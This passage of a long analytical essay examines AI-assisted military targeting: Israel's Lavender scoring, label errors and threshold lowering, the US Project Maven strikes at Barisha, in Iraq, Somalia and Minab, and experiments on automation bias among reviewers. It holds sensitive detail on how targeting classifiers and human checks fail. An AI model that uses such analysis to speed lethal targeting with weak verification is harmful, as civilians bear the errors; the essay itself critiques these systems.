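> probability of membership = probability of being labeled / c

where c is the share of all members whom the army has already labeled. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 adults includes 30,000 members, and the army has files on 6,000 of them, so c is 20%. Among 100 people with a certain pattern of calls and contacts, ten are on file. If those ten are a fifth of the members in the group, the group has 50 members, and anyone in it has a 50% chance of being one.

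But c depends on the total number of members, which nobody knows. If there were only 12,000, the army would already have half of them on file, and the same 100 people would include only 20 members. The ranking would stay the same, but every probability would drop by more than half. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe Lavender's score as a statistical "likeness" to known cases, stretched over a scale from 1 to 100. The score therefore isn't necessarily a calibrated probability.

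The assumption of a random draw is even less realistic. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel hadn't routinely tracked them before the war. The known members were therefore probably more senior, or more careless with their phones, than the people the army wanted to find. A classifier trained on commanders may learn to recognise men who get calls from many people, which would include a few junior fighters and many civilians, such as clinic managers and football coaches.

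Positive-unlabeled learning also makes errors hard to count. When an unlabeled person gets a high score, he may be a hidden member or a civilian with similar habits, and the training data don't show which he is. SKYNET's random selectors posed the same problem. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh on the method itself, which can give accurate probabilities when its assumptions hold, but it is a fair criticism of using the method to decide whom to attack when nobody has tested those assumptions.

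### Civil defence workers in the training data

The method also depends on accurate positive examples. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who do rescue work. He objected that this would lead the system to pick out other people who communicate like civilians.

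Wrong labels can harm many more people than those mislabelled. Suppose Gaza has 3,000 civil defence workers, none of them fighters, whose jobs give them a recognisable pattern of calls, and the army has labelled 300 of them as operatives in the training data. One in ten people with this pattern is now a positive example, as in the group of 100 above. With c at 20%, the classifier gives all 3,000 a 50% chance of membership, compared with a population average of 3%, even though nobody had ever listed 2,700 of them as operatives.

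An ordinary test would not reveal the mistake, because if the developers held back some of the 300 from training and the system then flagged them, each one would count as a success.

Errors of this kind are hard to avoid when an armed group also runs a government. One officer asked whether a person counts as an operative if they help Hamas without a salary, or if they left years ago. Human Rights Watch notes that Israeli authorities define terrorist groups broadly and have banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank under that label, but it has no evidence that such labels entered Lavender. The army's targeting procedure is narrower. According to the IDF, people are lawful targets if they belong to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. A rescue worker on a ministry payroll does not meet either condition.

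### What "90% accurate" could mean

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found that Lavender was 90% accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas", and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists. The army's account doesn't mention such a test.

Lavender had already selected everyone in the sample, so the 90% measures precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were marked wrongly. If the sample contained 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from 86% to 93%, or from roughly 5,100 down to 2,600 people wrongly marked.

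People often take "90% accurate" to mean instead a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. If 30,000 of 1,000,000 adults were members, such a system would flag 27,000 members and 97,000 others, a precision of 22%. That list of 124,000 people would be more than three times as long as the one the officers described, so this reading doesn't fit unless the army attacked only the highest scorers.

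The first reading also has a problem, because a list of 37,000 with 90% precision would contain 33,300 members, more than the 30,000 assumed in this example. If Hamas and Islamic Jihad had 30,000 fighters, at least 7,000 people were listed wrongly, even if Lavender found every fighter. If they had 40,000, 90% precision would require Lavender to have found 83% of them while wrongly flagging about 0.4% of everyone else. That would be impressive accuracy for identifying junior men whom Israel hadn't been tracking.

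The two figures more likely describe different lists. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people "at its peak" and that the number changed with the threshold. The sample probably came from a shorter list of people with higher scores, in which case 3,700 is too low.

The sample's value also depends on who judged it and what evidence they used. If the checkers looked at the same call records and database entries that Lavender had used, they could easily repeat its mistakes. A program and a hurried analyst could both mistake a rescue worker who often phones police commanders for a Hamas affiliate. Checking the sample against captured membership rolls, or running a blind check of the kind missing from the SKYNET slides, would have been a better test. Abraham's sources don't say whether anyone did either.

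Abraham uses "affiliation" inconsistently. He reports 90% accuracy on affiliation with Hamas, then concludes that the remaining 10% were not in its military wing. But people can be affiliated with Hamas without being in the military wing. If 15 of every 90 confirmed cases were police officers, clerks or former members, the share of fighters would be 75%, and 9,250 of the 37,000 would not be fighters.

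### Lowering the threshold

The pressure for targets began with Israel's top leaders. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, +972, 30 November 2026) retells an exchange first reported by the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the army's top commander, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that Israeli planes had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why they hadn't hit 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets.

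B. described the same pressure lower in the chain of command. He said his superiors shouted "Bring us more targets" and that, on days when too few people scored high enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer said he once added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

A lower threshold reduces precision, and the average hides how much. In this invented example, the army starts with a list of 25,000 and then lowers the threshold to get 12,000 more names:

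| | People | Members | Others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 25,000 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 90% |
| Names added | 12,000 | 4,800 | 7,200 | 40% |
| Longer list | 37,000 | 27,300 | 9,700 | 74% |

A typical new target has a 40% chance of being a member, but an officer who knows that the longer list is 74% right may think the chance is 74%. If the army lowers the threshold because it has already attacked everyone it could find on the original list, that day's strikes all fall on the added names, and the 90% from the earlier sample doesn't apply to any of them.

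B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then brought up civil defence staff and police officers, "on whom it would be a shame to waste bombs". A broader definition can leave the measured precision at 90% even though the people on the list are less dangerous, because a police officer now counts as a correct result.

The officers also defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he said. Grief and anger can distort an analyst's judgement, but the officers gave no error rate for human analysts to compare with the system's. People suffering from the same grief also chose the threshold and the definition. Another source argued that checking every junior militant would take too much time in a war, so the army had to accept some mistakes.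 Weighing those priorities would require knowing how many mistakes there were at the threshold in use.

### Twenty seconds per name

Before the war, an officer who proposed to kill someone at home had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. This was manageable when the targets were a few dozen commanders. After 7 October, the officers said, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a potential target, whatever his rank. Spending an hour on each of 37,000 people would have taken 100 analysts 37 days at ten hours a day, whereas spending 20 seconds on each takes about 206 hours of work in total.

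B. said that officers checked Lavender's choices at first, but later confirmed only that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, because the military wings had no female members. B. said he had contributed nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval".

This check catches few errors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people marked are marked wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women raises precision from 90% to about 92%, and all 80 wrongly marked men stay on the list. More care in those 20 seconds would not have helped, because a man's voice doesn't reveal whether he is a fighter. Even a reviewer with no tendency to defer to machines would have had almost no basis for disagreeing.

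A correct name could also lead the army to the wrong person. A tool called Where's Daddy? tracked people marked as targets and alerted officers when they came home. According to B., a target would often give his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb that person in his house with his family. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way. A manual check of names in October couldn't detect phones that changed hands later.

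The army told Abraham that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. Its later account adds that regulations forbid using technology in place of people to identify targets. Both statements may accurately describe the rules, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. The army gives no figures for how long analysts spent on each case or how many of Lavender's suggestions they rejected. Such figures would be the best evidence against the claim that analysts rubber-stamped its suggestions.

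The officers' account isn't entirely consistent either. One of them, E., said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. But Abraham dates the approval to rely on Lavender to about two weeks in, and another source said that the tracking system began to include everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Practice may have varied between units, or someone may have misremembered. The timing makes a large difference to how many people died because of a Lavender score, and none of the sources gave that number.

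Senior commanders may not have known when AI was involved. According to a former senior military official cited by the NZ Herald, intelligence reports to senior leaders didn't show whether a finding came from analysts or from AI. A commander who thinks an analyst and a program identified a man independently may be counting the program's finding twice.

### Later evidence

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a leaked Israeli intelligence database of militants. In May 2025, the database listed about 8,900 named members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, and the named militants made up about 17% of that total. The army said the reported figures were incorrect.

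Even if these figures are right, they don't measure how accurate Lavender was. They cover deaths from the whole war, including shelling, ground fighting and strikes that didn't involve Lavender. The share of militants among the dead also depends on how many bystanders each strike killed. If every strike killed one correctly identified militant and five civilians in the same house, militants would make up 17% of the dead. The share would be the same if half the labels were wrong and each strike killed the labeled person and two civilian bystanders. The database may also omit fighters whom nobody identified, or include civilians whom the army had wrongly labeled.

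Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that on 1 October 2026 the army denied that its binding directives had ever automatically authorised strikes with a fixed number of civilian deaths.

That denial was part of its reply to *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *‘NAZA’*, by the film's directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), describes interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They write that in many cases the man the army wanted to kill turned out not to be in the house. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional.

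The film's 24 witnesses may include some of the six in the 2024 report, because Abraham also wrote that report and the directors say that they had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. Treating the film as independent confirmation of the report would therefore be double counting, though any new witnesses do add something.

The army first replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. It later argued that they knew only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest. Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the army also complained that the filmmakers hadn't put the allegations to it before release. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* adds that air force operations staff and military lawyers take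 part in targeting decisions, and that the air force sometimes diverted missiles in flight when civilians appeared.

The point about early stages is a reasonable objection to intelligence officers' claims about commanders' motives. It matters less for Lavender, because the early stage is where someone becomes a suspected militant. A lawyer who weighs expected civilian deaths against the value of a target normally assumes that the target is a militant. If that assumption is wrong, even a careful later review will weigh the wrong things. Two of the 2024 sources, A. and B., had also worked in target operation rooms, so they had seen more than intelligence analysis.

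Ben Daniel makes the broadest claim for AI's importance. He argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing and that AI gave them the means, by turning it into thousands of strikes that each looked legally defensible. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Software that produces targets probably contributed to that speed. But the 15,000 targets included buildings, which Lavender doesn't select, and the total doesn't show how many came from any program. The cabinet exchange is also partial evidence against Ben Daniel's claim. When Halevi said that he lacked approved targets, Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed on a similar scale without scoring anyone. Experts in law and AI warfare had already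 told +972 Magazine in 2024 that the killing came from human decisions.

In a June 2026 paper, *Automating civilian harm*, international law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In their interview, they describe a system in which everyone who scores above the threshold becomes a target. If Lavender worked that way, whoever set the threshold accepted in advance that a certain share of the targets would be civilians, without knowing which ones.

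A known error rate doesn't by itself make an attack unlawful, since soldiers who identify targets by eye also make mistakes. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions and to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The lawfulness of a strike therefore depends largely on whether an analyst examined the evidence about each person first. In the army's account, Lavender only suggested where to look, whereas B.'s account implies that the army had the raw intelligence on each man and decided that nobody needed to read it.

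## Project Maven and US strikes, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven, the best-known American targeting aid, began by detecting objects rather than scoring people as Lavender does. The Pentagon started it in 2017 so that software could find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video. Google was an early partner but pulled out in 2018 after protests over its role, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the detections on one screen with many other kinds of intelligence. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for it.

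### From a detection to a target list

An object detector learns from images in which people have drawn boxes around the things it should find. On a new image, it draws its own boxes and gives each one a class, such as "truck", and a score. The software drops the boxes that score below a threshold and displays the rest.

A box around a truck doesn't show whose truck it is, so Maven adds other sources. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, describes a project meant to combine live data from drones, radar, satellites and text to detect threats, track targets and analyse patterns of life. At a Palantir conference in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in that year's war with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that the system merged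 imagery, radar signals and electronic communications into a "common operating picture". It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed the direction of attack and the munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

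Accounts differ on what language models add to Maven. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude scans and summarises documents for the system. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. These accounts may be consistent if a "point of interest" becomes a target once an officer accepts it. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief stated that a government version of xAI's Grok had contributed to Maven workflows behind strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. "Contributed" could mean anything from tidying up a report to ranking the targets.

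Each step from image to target list can discard some uncertainty. Suppose a detector gives an 80% chance that a shape under some trees is a truck. If it is a truck, there is a 75% chance that an intercepted radio signal came from it, and if the signal did, a 70% chance that it belongs to a rocket unit. Software that passes on only the most likely answer at each step will put an icon for a rocket unit's truck on the map, even though the chance that all three answers are right is 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 42%. Once someone copies the icon to a target list, the entry may look just like one for a truck that a pilot saw at close range.

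This example shows how a detection can lose its error margin, but it doesn't show that Maven drops it. Neither Albergotti's description of the screen nor Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) mentions confidence scores or makes clear what an operator sees. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which adopted Maven's computer vision, created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Unless the disclosure also gives an error rate, readers learn that AI generated a finding but not how far to trust it.

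### How accurate the detections are

Few accuracy figures are public, and those that are come with little detail. Airwars reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys hinder Maven, and that its accuracy can fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of Shabibi's investigation, the journalist Katrina Manson writes in her 2026 book *Project Maven* that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

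Neither account defines "accuracy", a problem shared by Lavender's reported 90%. A detector with 30% sensitivity misses most of the enemy's trucks, while in one with 30% precision, about seven of every ten objects labeled as trucks are something else, such as a tractor, a shed or a shadow. Manson's figures describe the first generation of models, so they are poor evidence about the software in use in 2026.

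### The vehicle at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer called Barakat was going home from an olive press with two friends. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partial use of his left hand.

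The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The object detection was correct, because there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was treating the people in it as a threat. A vehicle near the compound might have carried fighters coming to help al-Baghdadi, but villagers use the same roads. A better detector doesn't help a commander distinguish fighters from villagers, and may make it harder. If software doubles the number of vehicles that observers had found, the commander has to judge twice as many in the same few minutes, and knows least about the new ones.

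### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. Airwars calls this the first such public declaration about individual strikes.

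One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon sent his family a condolence letter in January 2025 and later acknowledged one civilian casualty from that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. If Maven helped select the target, his is the first civilian death in an AI-assisted strike that any military has acknowledged.

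CENTCOM told Airwars and The Independent that its internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", but also that it had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second statement makes the first much weaker evidence that AI was not used. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and says they have not so far examined the technology used to choose targets. An investigation that left this out would find no indication of AI whether or not the planners had used it.

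Even if investigators proved that Maven found the car, this would not necessarily be a case of mistaken identity, because the car may have been the intended target and al-Rawi a bystander whom nobody saw. Investigators would need to know what the detector marked, what the analysts concluded from it and whether anyone checked the street. The useful reform here would be to record what each piece of software contributed to each strike.

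### Somalia before and after Maven

Without such records, researchers can only compare periods. Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars, which tracks alleged US strikes in the country, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Shabibi published the result in November 2026. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

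| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 or more |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so deadlier strikes account for only about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in four.

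Maven could still be responsible for the extra strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. But other things changed at almost the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama's near-certainty standard there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without Maven.

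A better test than the one Airwars ran would compare the period after December 2017 with only the part of its "before" period, about nine months, that came after the rules were loosened. This would hold the rules roughly constant. If strikes and deaths had already jumped by the summer of 2017, Maven couldn't explain that jump. But nine months contain few strikes, and the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI.

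Shabibi doesn't attribute the whole increase to Maven and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample. The narrower conclusion that there is no evidence of AI having reduced harm fits the Somali figures, but they don't show that AI increased harm either. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali figures don't support that claim.

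### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that the system's users had quadrupled, its daily AI data consumption had grown eightfold, and it had cut the time CENTCOM needed to coordinate targeting.

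A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long anyone took to choose each target, because many teams work in parallel and the military had prepared much of its list long before. Albergotti's sources distinguish between these deliberate targets, which analysts select in advance using intelligence and satellite images, and unknown or moving targets, for which AI is mostly designed. CENTCOM's list has grown over decades, and military lawyers review it.

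When attackers strike targets faster, they act on more of the target list's errors in a given time. If one entry in 500 were a civilian building (an invented rate), a campaign against 1,000 targets would hit two such buildings, and one against 13,000 would hit 26. The list would be no less accurate, but attackers working through it faster would have less time to learn from the first mistake.

### The school in Minab

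On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Just Security describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents, and the second hit that room directly. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials.

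The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school got its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

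An American intelligence analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. But The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, writes that the analyst's tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but no one updated the entry. CENTCOM officers then reportedly drew up coordinates from the old data without checking them against current images.

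The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. Using such old imagery was a serious lapse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from about 2019 would already have shown the wall, the separate entrances and the play area. The "military" label was older than the picture, and whoever looked at the picture apparently accepted the label.

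Early accounts of AI's part differed. Critics blamed it within days, while officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. In September, US media reported that Pentagon investigators had identified three causes: flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. In *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relays that some CENTCOM staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

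On this evidence, outdated data was the main cause of the Minab school strike. Somebody had put the building on the target list years earlier, and people had several chances to correct the error. None of these accounts describes software that combined weak clues into a threat score for the school, as Lavender reportedly does for people, or a model that misclassified a playground as a parade ground.

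If every review consults the same database, five reviews provide no more evidence than one. A label also becomes less reliable with age. If 1% of listed buildings change use each year, about 10% of the entries will be wrong after ten years and about 18% after twenty, yet an old entry can look exactly like a new one. The Decoder reports that target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes that old.

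Staff who expected Maven to catch stale entries may also have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance that this building's entry was current. If the software could not detect that the building had changed use, the lack of a warning was no evidence either way. Trust in AI could therefore have contributed to the strike even though AI did not create the error.

Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Albergotti's argument is plausible for software set up to compare old and new images, or to check every target against public maps. A language model that only summarised the official database would have repeated the wrong entry. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally send a target for automated image comparison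 only after noticing an anomaly, so the check was least likely to happen where they had missed something.

By late November, the Pentagon still hadn't published the official findings of its probe into the Iran school strike. Members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had held up a review of the intelligence. The findings could change this assessment, for example if they showed that Maven had moved the site up the list that morning or that an officer had skipped an optional check of the intelligence because the system showed no warning.

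The Pentagon had also dropped some of its safeguards against this kind of mistake. The civilian harm plan that followed the Kabul strike called for mapping in detail where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing work can speed up such errors.

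### The military's case

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is the strongest figure in Maven's favour. They add that the corps's first test of the system, in 2020, did not go especially well, so the gain took soldiers and engineers some years to achieve. They also note that large staffs with rigorous procedures make terrible mistakes without AI, such as the NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015.

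Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, wrote during the Iran war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar case to the Senate in the spring, naming "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Much of the time Maven saves was surely spent on drudgery that few people would want back, such as retyping coordinates from one program into another. A commander who has current information on one screen may also notice a conflict between two sources that would once have been kept in separate offices.

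The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 implies that each person handles 100 times as much work, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If a team of 20 split the work of reviewing them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is longer than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender, but hardly long enough to find an analyst's note in another database. The time saved could go into checking fewer targets more thoroughly, but Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries are using these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible.

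Witnesses raised the same concern in Congress on 16 September 2026, warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). This was probably the hearing on military AI and human rights announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses described what could go wrong but did not measure how often it does. Minab supports their warning only in part, because several people had reviewed that target over years rather than seconds. They lacked the one piece of information that mattered, and more time helps reviewers when they have new information to examine.

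Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, concludes that armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, agreeing in advance which judgements stay human. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI for the first five years, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That might have helped at Barisha, if a second source could have shown who was in the vehicle. At Minab the rule might not have applied, because the target apparently came from an old list. Even if it had, the official database was a source without AI, and checking the school against it would have reinforced the mistake.

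## Experiments on automation bias in identifying targets

With every targeting aid described so far, a person is supposed to approve the strike, and armed forces cite this approval as the safeguard against wrong labels. It works only if the reviewer is more likely to approve a right label than a wrong one. Bayes' rule can express this, because the reviewer's verdict is further evidence about the target.

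### Approval as a clue

Suppose a reviewer approves true targets at a rate *a* and false ones at a rate *b*. Approval then has a likelihood ratio of *a*/*b*:

> odds after approval = odds before review × a/b

If half the people on a list are members of the armed group, and a reviewer approves 90% of the members and 30% of the others, the ratio of the two approval rates is 3, and 75% of the approved people are members. A reviewer who approves everyone, or who rejects a third of the names at random, has a ratio of 1, and half the approved people are still members. An army could publish the random reviewer's rejection rate as proof of careful checking, but the approved names would be no more reliable than the original list.

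The two rates have to describe people on the list, not people in general. The check that Israeli officers described for Lavender only confirmed that the target was a man. If the group has no female members, *a* is 100%. Among randomly chosen adults, *b* would be about 50% and the ratio 2, but a list of suspected fighters is mostly male. In the earlier example, 80 of every 100 people marked wrongly were men, so the ratio is 1.25. If 50% of the list was right, the check would raise that to 56%. If the software had used sex as a feature and 98 of the 100 were men, the ratio would be 1.02.

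Reviewers can err in two opposite ways. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence, raises *b*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, lowers *a*. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) links automation bias to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in which Patriot missile crews relied on faulty automated identification. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of algorithm aversion. By its account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

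### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most test rounds, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" after their first answer and could change it. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, but whether the advice was right was determined by chance.

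People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The differences are fairly small, though, and few people were in the group with the most knowledge and experience. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

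Less skilled participants also switched their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score.

Switching can be the right choice, since the advice may be correct. For a reviewer, it matters more whether people switch in the right cases than whether they switch at all. Among participants who had done poorly in practice and had little background in AI, about half of the switches that affected accuracy improved it, no better than chance. Among those with the most AI background, the figure was nearly 70%.

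The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, and guessing would give 2.5. Many participants could hardly do the task, so they had little evidence of their own to add. For them, the experiment measured how people respond to advice when they don't know the answer.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

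| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, share of rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds compared | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimates account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Although the cadets made only 20 such errors, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets, 15.0% to 21.3% for the public).

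Kahn and colleagues suggest that military and AI training explains the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public participants came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey said the adviser had been extensively tested, and they treated AI and human advisers almost the same. Responding to evidence of testing is usually sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was wrong just as often as the other one. A developer's assurance was therefore enough to make trained people defer more.

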